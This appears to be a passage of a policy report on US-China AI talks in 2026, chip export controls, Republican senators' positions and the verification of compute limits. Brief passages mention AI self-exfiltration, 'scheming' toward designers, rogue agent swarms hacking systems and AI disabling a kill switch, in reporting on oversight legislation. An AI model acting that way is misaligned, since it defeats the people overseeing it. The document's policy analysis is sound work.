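Trump spent much of September 2026 playing down the dangers of AI. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on a visit to Ireland he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He attributed warnings about the technology to unnamed "negative forces" and did not want to lose the American edge over China. His "hoax" post went further and dismissed the danger itself. At the UN General Assembly that month, he used his new name for AI, "super intelligence".

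The weekend before Xi arrived in Washington, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on this channel in that weekend's meetings. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the discussions as part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues, which helps explain why the Treasury secretary was negotiating about AI. It also means that the AI talks could suffer if the trade talks went badly.

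On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet. In its title, the White House promised "a fair and reciprocal relationship with China", so the administration was already using the language that an agreement would need to attract Republicans. Xi used similar language in November, when he called for relations grounded in "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Both governments could easily promise reciprocity because the dialogue gave them almost no duties to compare.

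Stan pointed out that the fact sheet did not define an incident. The American proposal had at least mentioned threats to national security. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that one of its models had copied itself to servers outside the company, Chinese officials could decide under the published terms that this was a domestic matter and not disclose it. American officials could do the same after an accident at an American laboratory.

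Even a well-defined channel is useful only if both governments answer when contacted. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that analysts valued the summit's working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That benefit would depend on officials getting used to contacting each other before a crisis.

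Kratsios defended the dialogue with China on X, writing that the United States was committed to talks but that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the administration had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. The Chinese government welcomed the dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

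The day after the announcement, Trump said he would "rather not integrate". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Taken literally, the first remark would rule out joint testing more clearly than it would rule out a hotline, since two governments can warn each other about accidents while keeping their laboratories separate. But Trump speaks loosely, and a single phrase is weak evidence about which technical arrangements he would accept.

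The administration took a similarly light approach at home, where six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Companies can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient, so Chinese negotiators would have little reason to treat one as a binding American limit.

### Shenzhen and the November deadline

Bessent gave the fullest official case for the talks on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the dialogue had begun "At President Trump's direction". He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity" and expected the need for risk management to grow as AI advanced.

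The speech is close to what advocates of a security agreement hope to hear from a Republican. Bessent presented contact with a rival as something a confident leading power does. He told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, and he did not ask them to trust China or to slow down. But he promised nothing that would require inspectors, so we can infer little from the speech about how he would defend an agreement that did require them.

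Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. The two leaders also had to cover trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so they can't have had much time for the details of AI safety. Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI, which he said should always remain "under human control".

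Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day and listed it among the trip's major achievements. It had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's version appears to cover more than nuclear weapons, though Bessent's two descriptions of it differed. As with the Geneva talks, Trump took over an idea from Biden's diplomacy with China, and Republicans generally do not seem to have treated it as a surrender.

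The understanding required little change from the United States, because a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither country could easily check whether the other's officers follow the understanding, because a signature on a launch order does not show whether the officer weighed the decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

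The Pentagon has also resisted letting others set such limits. Early in 2026 it broke with Anthropic, partly because the company would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials said they had no plans to use the models that way, but that a supplier should not decide the matter. They might object at least as strongly to detailed limits negotiated with Beijing, even if they accepted the general principle that Bessent described.

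It is unclear whether the dialogue met by November, as the two governments had planned. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and on 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. The leaders did discuss AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump mentioned a shared interest in superintelligence and that the two had agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo is an aggregator, and the guardrails may be the understanding on military decisions under another name. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, with named delegations and an agenda. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

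There is also no sign yet that officials have exchanged the testing practices Bessent mentioned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Step | Date | Kind of agreement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New talks on AI safety | May 2026 | Contact | Meeting |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | September 2026 | Contact | An exchange by November |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | Contact | Warnings, for incidents nobody has defined |
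| Exchange of testing practices | Expected in November 2026 | Early step towards testing | Sharing methods, with no duty to share results |
| People involved in major military decisions | November 2026 | Use | Human involvement, without verification |

The administration went from making contact with China to using that contact within about six months, which is quick for two rivals, and Bessent has raised the possibility of some cooperation on testing. But every step so far has been a political commitment that required no inspectors or vote and did not limit how American companies train their models. The talks still have no equivalent to the hardest parts of the INF Treaty, such as the inspectors at the factory gates.

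Trump's support for these steps also has a personal basis. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark gives little reason to expect an agreement to outlast his term.

### The fight over chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tried to close a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent computing power from overseas data centres that had bought them. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

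The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips (Catalini and Rugaber, *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*), but it said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had shipped them to China.

Bessent used the scandal to criticise Lutnick in public. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but "Commerce has the pen". *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he also confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting two days after the midterms. The Commerce Department denied that this conversation took place.

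Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick held back because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Curi and Caputo checked the official register and found that his department had not added any companies to its main blacklist, the Entity List, in more than a year. The department defended itself in a joint statement with the Justice Department, saying it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and questioned Alice Huang in 2025, before prosecutors took the lead.

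The Commerce Department published the new rule, but it was written "by and at" the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, said the wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). Hours after the White House ordered the crackdown, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision. He worried that a tough measure could cause "a blow-up with China".

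This dispute does not fit the usual division between hawks who want controls and doves who want talks. Bessent runs the AI talks with China and also pushed for tighter chip controls. Lutnick reportedly resisted the controls to protect trade, and his views on an AI agreement are much less clear. Rubio, who is secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw a memo setting out the problems with Megaspeed. Kratsios, the official who has spoken most strongly against global governance, supports dialogue.

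Bessent's combination of negotiation and chip controls is the one most likely to persuade skeptical Republicans. Conservatives who credit the INF Treaty to American missiles believe that pressure made those negotiations succeed, and chip controls are his form of pressure. If Cukierman and Tommasi are right about hawks, his record on Megaspeed should also make his support for an agreement more convincing, because it suggests that he would refuse a bad one. But China may want looser controls in return, and Bessent would find it awkward to loosen them in exchange for a Chinese promise.

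China welcomed Trump to Shenzhen days after his government tightened its chip controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the things that could strain the détente, but the meeting still produced an understanding on AI. So far, Beijing has been willing to discuss AI safety without first getting relief from the chip controls. It might ask for much more in exchange for accepting a limit on its own AI development.

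### Bargaining, opposition or division

Trump may be dismissing guardrails so that China will offer more for them, which would reconcile his hard words with the agreements. This explanation is more plausible because Bessent negotiates on AI and trade in the same meetings, and the tariff truce with China expires on 10 January 2027. Reagan's zero option also looked like propaganda for years before it became a treaty.

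But Reagan had told Moscow exactly what he wanted, and Trump has not publicly asked China for anything on AI beyond contact and human control of weapons. If he wanted verified limits on good terms, there should be some trace of a demand for them, perhaps a leaked American proposal for inspections or a complaint that Beijing had refused one. His officials have made such demands about China's nuclear arsenal. He also expressed reluctance about guardrails just after the September announcement, when the immediate negotiation was over. He might have been setting out an opening position for the next round, but it is just as plausible that he meant it.

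There is stronger evidence that the administration has settled on opposing limits on AI. Vance rejected a focus on safety in February 2025. Trump took much the same position on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, when he was still opposing global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

However, these statements were nearly always aimed at global governance, meaning rules that the UN or another large body would set and interpret. Under an agreement with China alone, the two countries could write the terms themselves, either could leave if it disliked the results, and other governments could not bind them by vote. A Republican could therefore consistently reject the UN's authority over AI and support a deal with Xi. The distinction could also cause friction, because China proposed a world AI cooperation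 organisation in July 2025 and wants other countries to help set the rules.

The action against Anthropic is harder to explain as simple opposition to limits. It suggests that officials object less to restraining AI companies than to letting anyone else decide when to do it. They might accept a testing agreement that left each government in charge of its own laboratories, but they would not accept a ceiling on training compute, because its purpose is to stop the American government from changing its policy whenever it likes.

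There is also plenty of evidence that the administration is divided, but most of it concerns chips. No senior official seems to have attacked the Super Intelligence Dialogue in public, and Kratsios's warning was about what the dialogue might become. Officials could agree on a hotline and still fight over a stronger proposal, once the Pentagon had to consider inspectors and the Commerce Department had to consider lost sales. The Megaspeed affair shows how such a fight might go. Several departments reportedly wanted action for months, one held it up, and even after the scandal broke, the president would not say which side was right.

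I think Trump opposes limits on American developers when he doesn't control those limits, and likes agreements with Xi that require him to give up little. This explains his actions better than a hidden plan for a grand bargain or a refusal to deal with China at all. If so, I would expect more contact, more promises about how AI is used and perhaps some sharing of test methods before he leaves office, but no limit on development.

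A serious AI accident could change that prediction. The administration restricted remote access to chips only after the Nvidia scandal made such access a political problem, and an accident might push Trump to act on safety in the same way. While he was calling the danger a hoax, his administration set up Bessent's channel to Beijing and the beginnings of a testing system, so he would already have both available.

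## How Republicans in Congress have acted

In September 2026, 17 senators, all Democrats, asked Trump to negotiate a formal AI agreement with Xi. Most Republican bills on AI and China aim to keep American chips away from Chinese companies. A few Republicans have written bills about losing control of AI, but those bills do not involve any other government. Hardly any Republicans in Congress have publicly connected loss of control with China, so their likely view of an agreement mostly has to be inferred.

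### Keeping chips out of China

On 6 November 2025, Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas, one of the Senate's best-known China hawks, and Democrat Chris Coons introduced a resolution on American dominance in AI. Such resolutions state an opinion and don't change the law. According to *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the resolution applauds efforts to deny China advanced chips and says American companies must build the next generation of models in the United States. Republicans Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Roger Wicker of Mississippi cosponsored it.

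The sponsors think a lack of compute is the main constraint on China. Coons's office put the American advantage at between 43 and 120 times China's computing power, while Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025 was five to one. The two figures probably measure different things, since the first appears to be based on each side's chip production and the second on clusters already running. If both countries accepted a ceiling at China's present level, the United States would give up 80% of its compute on Epoch AI's ratio and about 98% on the sponsors' lower figure, so a senator who believes the sponsors has more reason to reject equal limits.

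The SAFE CHIPS Act of December 2025 would have limited Trump's power to relax controls on chip exports. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska filed it with Coons, McCormick cosponsored it, and Cotton helped to present it. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have had to deny buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any AI chip more advanced than those they could already get. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before changing the rules. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post called the bill a rare effort by members of Trump's own party to stop him relaxing the controls. Congress had not passed the bill when Trump approved H200 sales a few days later.

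Republicans had been even more cautious earlier in 2025, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. When Trump allowed sales of the weaker H20, no Republican joined Democrats in seeking testimony from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Republicans also took no action while Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. John Moolenaar of Michigan, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was an exception and openly opposed the H20 sales.

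Jim Banks of Indiana took a less confrontational approach. He wanted to restrict chip exports to China, but his GAIN AI Act would only have required chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers first. His spokesperson told Axios that Banks "trusts the president's judgment" on China. The Senate put a similar requirement into its annual defence bill, as Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* reported. Nvidia opposed the requirement, and the final law left it out.

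These senators would not necessarily oppose an AI agreement. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants to stop chip sales to China and also signed the September letter asking for an agreement. A Republican could hold the same two views. Cotton has sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips. That might help inspectors check compliance with an agreement, as well as help customs officers. But if China demanded chips in exchange for accepting limits, the senators behind the SAFE CHIPS Act would probably be among the first to object.

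### The challenge over Nvidia

Republicans became bolder after losing both chambers in the midterms. On 20 November 2026, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. They were worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Jerusalem Post reported in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, an AI marketplace, were all Chinese.

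In a report published the same day, the two chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Their warning contrasted with Trump's friendly tone in Shenzhen, but they also asked him to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. A testing agreement could in theory give American officials useful information about Chinese models that American companies already use, but the chairmen preferred to get rid of those models.

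Some Republicans in Congress have opposed the White House on chip exports to China. In July 2025, after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips there, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

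Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours on 1 December. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that he repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he had not believed Alice Huang was a Chinese agent. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of willful blindness to the military uses of Nvidia's chips. Moolenaar called him "very naive about the challenge we face from China". Ro Khanna, a Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said afterwards that Vance had called Nvidia's board to urge Huang's return.

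Two days later Huang appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that he admitted smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, and Ricketts questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. That was a sharper challenge than anything Republicans had done in 2025, because it targeted a member of Trump's cabinet.

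The change has at least two plausible causes. Trump was weaker after the elections, and the suspicion of espionage let Republicans criticise his friends on security grounds without attacking his diplomacy. In both years, though, Republicans who disagreed with Trump about China usually wanted him to be tougher, so he can rely less on their deference if an AI agreement includes concessions on chips. A hearing is still a fairly safe way to disagree with a president, since nobody has to cast a recorded vote against him.

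Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's chairman, opened the hearing by saying that national security was the government's one preeminent function. He described AI as a race that would have a winner and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not raise the possibility that an American company could lose control of its own model. At another hearing of his committee in June, Banks had said that "the nation that leads in AI will set the terms of the world's economy" (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

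Calling an agreement a matter of national security may not help much with senators who think this way, because they already treat AI as a security issue and conclude that America has to win. An advocate would have to persuade them that some dangers would remain even after America won.

### Republicans who worry about loss of control

Republican senators have been willing to oppose the AI industry on domestic policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. But many Republicans wanted to preserve their states' powers or protect children online, so the vote is weak evidence that they worry about losing control of AI.

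Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone much further. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Officials would run classified tests to estimate the chance of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who designed or operate it.

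A company that refused to take part in the programme, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could probably afford. The bill bans release only when a developer stays out of the programme or withholds information, so a company could legally release a model that had done badly in the tests. The sponsors mainly want the government to find out how dangerous the models are before Congress decides what to do.

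The bill's later steps are more ambitious. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, including automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The United States would need something like this monitoring to show China that American companies were obeying a cap on training, but Hawley and Blumenthal did not propose the monitoring for that purpose. Their bill does not name China or mention an international agreement, and it refers to foreign adversaries only as people who might turn AI into a weapon.

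The bill had gone almost a year without a vote when, in early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how members of both parties revived old proposals and started new ones within about a week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They could now cite actual break-ins as well as predictions, so their argument was easier to make to hawks.

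Senator Blackburn seems to have adopted part of the same plan. Her office's long draft AI bill has sections headed "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and "obligation to participate", which match headings in Hawley's bill. But these sections take up one title of a draft that also covers children's online safety and AI companions for minors, so testing may not be her main interest.

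Two House Republicans have worked with Democrats on similar problems. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu want to require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate. The switch would help only if the system could not disable it or copy itself elsewhere first. Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan are promoting the Frontier Act, a broader bill to regulate AI.

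| Bill | Republican sponsor | What it would do | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Senate | Make developers of the largest models submit to government testing | Foreign adversaries as possible attackers, no agreement |
| Kill switch bill | Nathaniel Moran, House | Require a way for a person to shut an AI system off | None in Solender's account |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte, House | Regulate AI comprehensively | None in Solender's account |

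The three proposals would mostly govern American companies. As written, Hawley's bill could also cover a Chinese company that released a large model in the United States, though American officials would struggle to collect a fine in China. None of the proposals would stop a laboratory in China from losing control of a model it kept there. Supporters of an agreement could therefore argue that domestic rules are not enough, but opponents could argue that those rules would slow Americans down while leaving China unrestricted. Republicans who worry about loss of control may not support diplomacy as a result.

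In January 2025, Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and to stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners. Depending on how officials interpreted it, such a law might prevent an American laboratory from sharing a safety test with a Chinese one. Hawley could still make an exception for an agreement between governments, but he would have to explain it to voters who know him as a China hawk.

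Republican leaders did not want to legislate on AI. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said on CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". According to Solender, Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. That same week, Trump called an AI takeover a hoax. So the Republicans who wanted regulation were working against both the president and their own leaders, who control which bills come to a vote.

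Democrats will control that schedule from January 2027. The Senate sent Hawley's bill, S. 2938, to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat and would normally become the chair. She also signed the letter to Trump about an agreement with Xi. The bill seems likely to have a better chance of a hearing under her than it had under Hawley's own party.

### The letter no Republican signed

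On 23 September, the day before Xi's summit with Trump was due to begin, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators sent Trump a letter asking for a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. They also called for human control over autonomous systems and for technological verification of any agreement, according to the text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

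The letter also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The senators compared the task to nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had produced agreements each side could check. Their requests therefore covered nearly the full range of possible agreements, from talks to a limit on development.

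The letter was a weak test of whether security language can win Republicans over. The Democrats promised to protect "American safety and leadership in AI", proposed verification and cited the Cold War precedent, and no Republican signed. But a Democrat had organised the letter six weeks before an election in which his party was trying to take the Senate, so few Republicans would have wanted to sign it even if they agreed with all of it. A similar letter from Cotton or Wicker would be a much better test.

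The letter also leaves some doubt about Democrats, since only 17 of the 47 members of their caucus signed it. Others may support an agreement but have had no interest in a pause, or may not have wanted to encourage Trump's diplomacy. Anyone who starts by counting 56 Democratic votes for a treaty is assuming much more agreement than the party has shown.

Steve Daines of Montana came closest among Republicans to welcoming talks. During the September summit, he said it was "very important" to see Trump and Xi working constructively and called the relationship "too big to fail", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He also listed AI among the subjects Bessent had discussed with China's vice-premier, but insisted that the United States had to stay ahead in AI. His position fits easily with a hotline or an agreement on military uses, but it gives no reason to expect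 him to support a cap on American AI training.

Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Ted Budd of North Carolina joined the Democrat Tim Kaine in asking Trump to use the summit to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Wicker, Britt, Scott, James Lankford and Ted Cruz also signed the request. In the same week, the Democrat Jeff Merkley accused Republicans of blocking his resolution during Xi's visit. The resolution opposed Chinese harassment of critics abroad. Republicans seem to have been more comfortable asking Trump to raise an issue with Xi than passing a measure that might cause embarrassment during the visit.

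No Republican member of Congress appears to have publicly and explicitly endorsed or rejected a verified AI agreement with China, which makes sense because senators gain little by committing to terms that nobody has written. Their silence does not rule out later support. Dole was cautious about the INF Treaty at first but later supported it.

### Possible Republican votes from January 2027

A treaty would need 11 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate if every Democrat supported it. At least 35 of the 44 have served before and so already have a record, because at most nine of the 19 new senators (CBS News, *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in*) can be Republicans. Nine of the other newcomers are Democrats who took Republican seats, in the states listed by Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, and the tenth is Peggy Flanagan,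 a Democrat who won the open seat in Minnesota.

The list below includes Republicans who have worried about loss of control or a similar danger, been open to dealing with Beijing, or supported arms control in the past. None of the senators listed has promised to vote for an AI treaty, so their possible support is an inference from this conduct.

| Senator | Reason to think a yes vote possible | Reason for doubt |
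|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Wrote the bill to test for loss of control | Wants to cut AI ties with China |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Voted for New START | No known position on an AI agreement |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Her draft bill has a similar testing programme | Ran for governor in 2026 and may leave the Senate |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Proposed oversight of extreme AI risks in 2024 | Concerned mainly with misuse, such as biological weapons |
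| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Has long favoured trade and diplomacy with China | Dislikes regulation |
| Chuck Grassley, Iowa | In the Senate for the votes of 1988 and 2003, and opposed neither treaty | Did not vote for New START |
| Mike Crapo, Idaho | In the Senate in 2003, when nobody opposed the Moscow Treaty | Did not vote for New START |

Only Hawley and Murkowski have done something that clearly bears on the question. Hawley has backed a serious bill about loss of control of AI, and Murkowski voted for a verified treaty with a rival when most of her party opposed it. Murkowski also crosses party lines more easily than most Republicans. Hanson reports that she endorsed Peltola for the House in 2022 and 2024, and a Democrat for governor of Alaska in October 2026, although she backed the Republican Sullivan for the Senate. If Hawley and Murkowski were the only Republicans to vote for a treaty,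 it would fall nine votes short.

The other five are much weaker prospects. Jerry Moran, who is not the Moran behind the kill switch bill, joined Mitt Romney and two members of the Democratic caucus in 2024 in proposing federal oversight of the most capable models because they were worried about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. A government can partly guard against those dangers without Beijing's help. Grassley and Crapo have only a weak connection to arms control, because the Moscow Treaty required so little. Daines is not on the list because his term ends in January, and whoever then holds his Montana seat would cast the vote.

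If all seven voted yes, the treaty would still be four votes short, or five if Blackburn left and her successor voted no. Passing the agreement as an ordinary law would take only four Republican senators, so the same seven would be more than enough. If only Hawley and Murkowski voted yes, the law would be two votes short. House Republicans such as Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran could also vote for the law, but the House doesn't vote on treaties.

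The seven also have little in common. None of them clearly appears under more than one of the three kinds of evidence, and terms that attracted one could drive away another. Paul might like an agreement that relaxed trade, which Hawley would presumably reject. Hawley might want compulsory government tests, which Paul would dislike. The generous count of seven therefore looks especially optimistic for a development limit, which would require all of them to accept the most.

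The missing votes would have to come from the other 37 Republicans. Seven of them (Cotton, Ricketts, McCormick, Wicker, Banks, Scott and Britt) have taken part in the China bills and hearings described above. The remaining 30 include the newcomers and senators who have done little on either subject, and many of them would probably look to colleagues they trust on defence. Cotton chaired the Intelligence Committee and Wicker the Armed Services Committee in the outgoing Senate, so either could be the hawkish specialist in the model by Kreps and colleagues. If Cotton told Republicans that the United States could catch China cheating, he might bring over more than four of them at once. He would also be the most damaging opponent, and everything he has sponsored so far is meant to widen the American lead that a development limit would give up.

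## Technical studies of whether limits on AI can be verified

Tom Cotton would need engineers to agree with him before he could credibly tell other Republicans that the United States would catch China cheating, and they could support him on some points. If China admitted inspectors, they could begin counting chips in declared data centres within about a year. Satellites can find most of the very large undeclared sites. But nobody has yet built and tested a reliable way to confirm what the chips have been computing when a government is determined to hide it.

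### What Nitze's standard requires

The standard of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator who worked on the INF Treaty in the 1980s. According to *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009), Nitze wanted the United States to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to "deny the other side the benefit". A senator could apply this standard to an AI agreement by asking how large a violation would have to be before it mattered, how soon the United States would find out, and what it could still do by then.

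Christopher Ford, who worked on arms control in two Republican administrations, argues that how large a hidden violation must be to matter depends on the treaty. He put China's arsenal in 2009 at 200 to 300 warheads and thought that secret material for 30 more would not entirely upset the balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. A limit on AI development looks more like the second case if its purpose is to keep a dangerous model from existing anywhere. One hidden training run could produce the model, and its owner could then copy it.

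James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations". Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the 1980s, had already criticised earlier negotiators for dismissing minor cheating as irrelevant and for treating the ability to observe Soviet weapons as almost the same as the ability to detect cheating. The second criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what work is being done inside.

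The standard also depends on the other country. In remarks published by the Acronym Institute, a later American official said the government considered that country's record of compliance and how hard it would be to respond to a violation. An inspection system could therefore be good enough for an agreement with Britain but not for the same agreement with China.

### Finding and counting the chips

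*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what countries declare and looking for what they leave out. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was honestly described and within the rules. They would also have to rule out secret work in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites would do little to prevent cheating if nobody could find the undeclared ones.

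Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without China's permission. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

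Counting chips may work better than searching for buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend a registry that records each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. They note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so a government could track new chips fairly easily. Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners and countries, but a tenth of them would be enough for a very large training run.

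Inspectors could check the registry by visiting declared data centres, reading the chips' serial numbers and installing cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could start almost immediately if governments agreed to it, because it needs no new technology.

In a less intrusive check, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip needs a secret key to stop another device from answering in its place, and nobody knows how well existing chips protect their keys. Scher and Thiergart expected the method to take two to four years to develop. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as new but feasible, and suggests that export controls would be a good way to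 test methods that a broader agreement might need. Republicans who back Cotton's Chip Security Act could therefore help to develop this part of verification without supporting an agreement.

Inspectors could also visit places that nobody has declared. If they choose sites at random, the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

where *h* is the share of candidate sites that contain hidden chips and *n* is the number of visits. If one site in a thousand did, 3,000 visits would give a 95% chance of finding one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States. It estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden network within two years.

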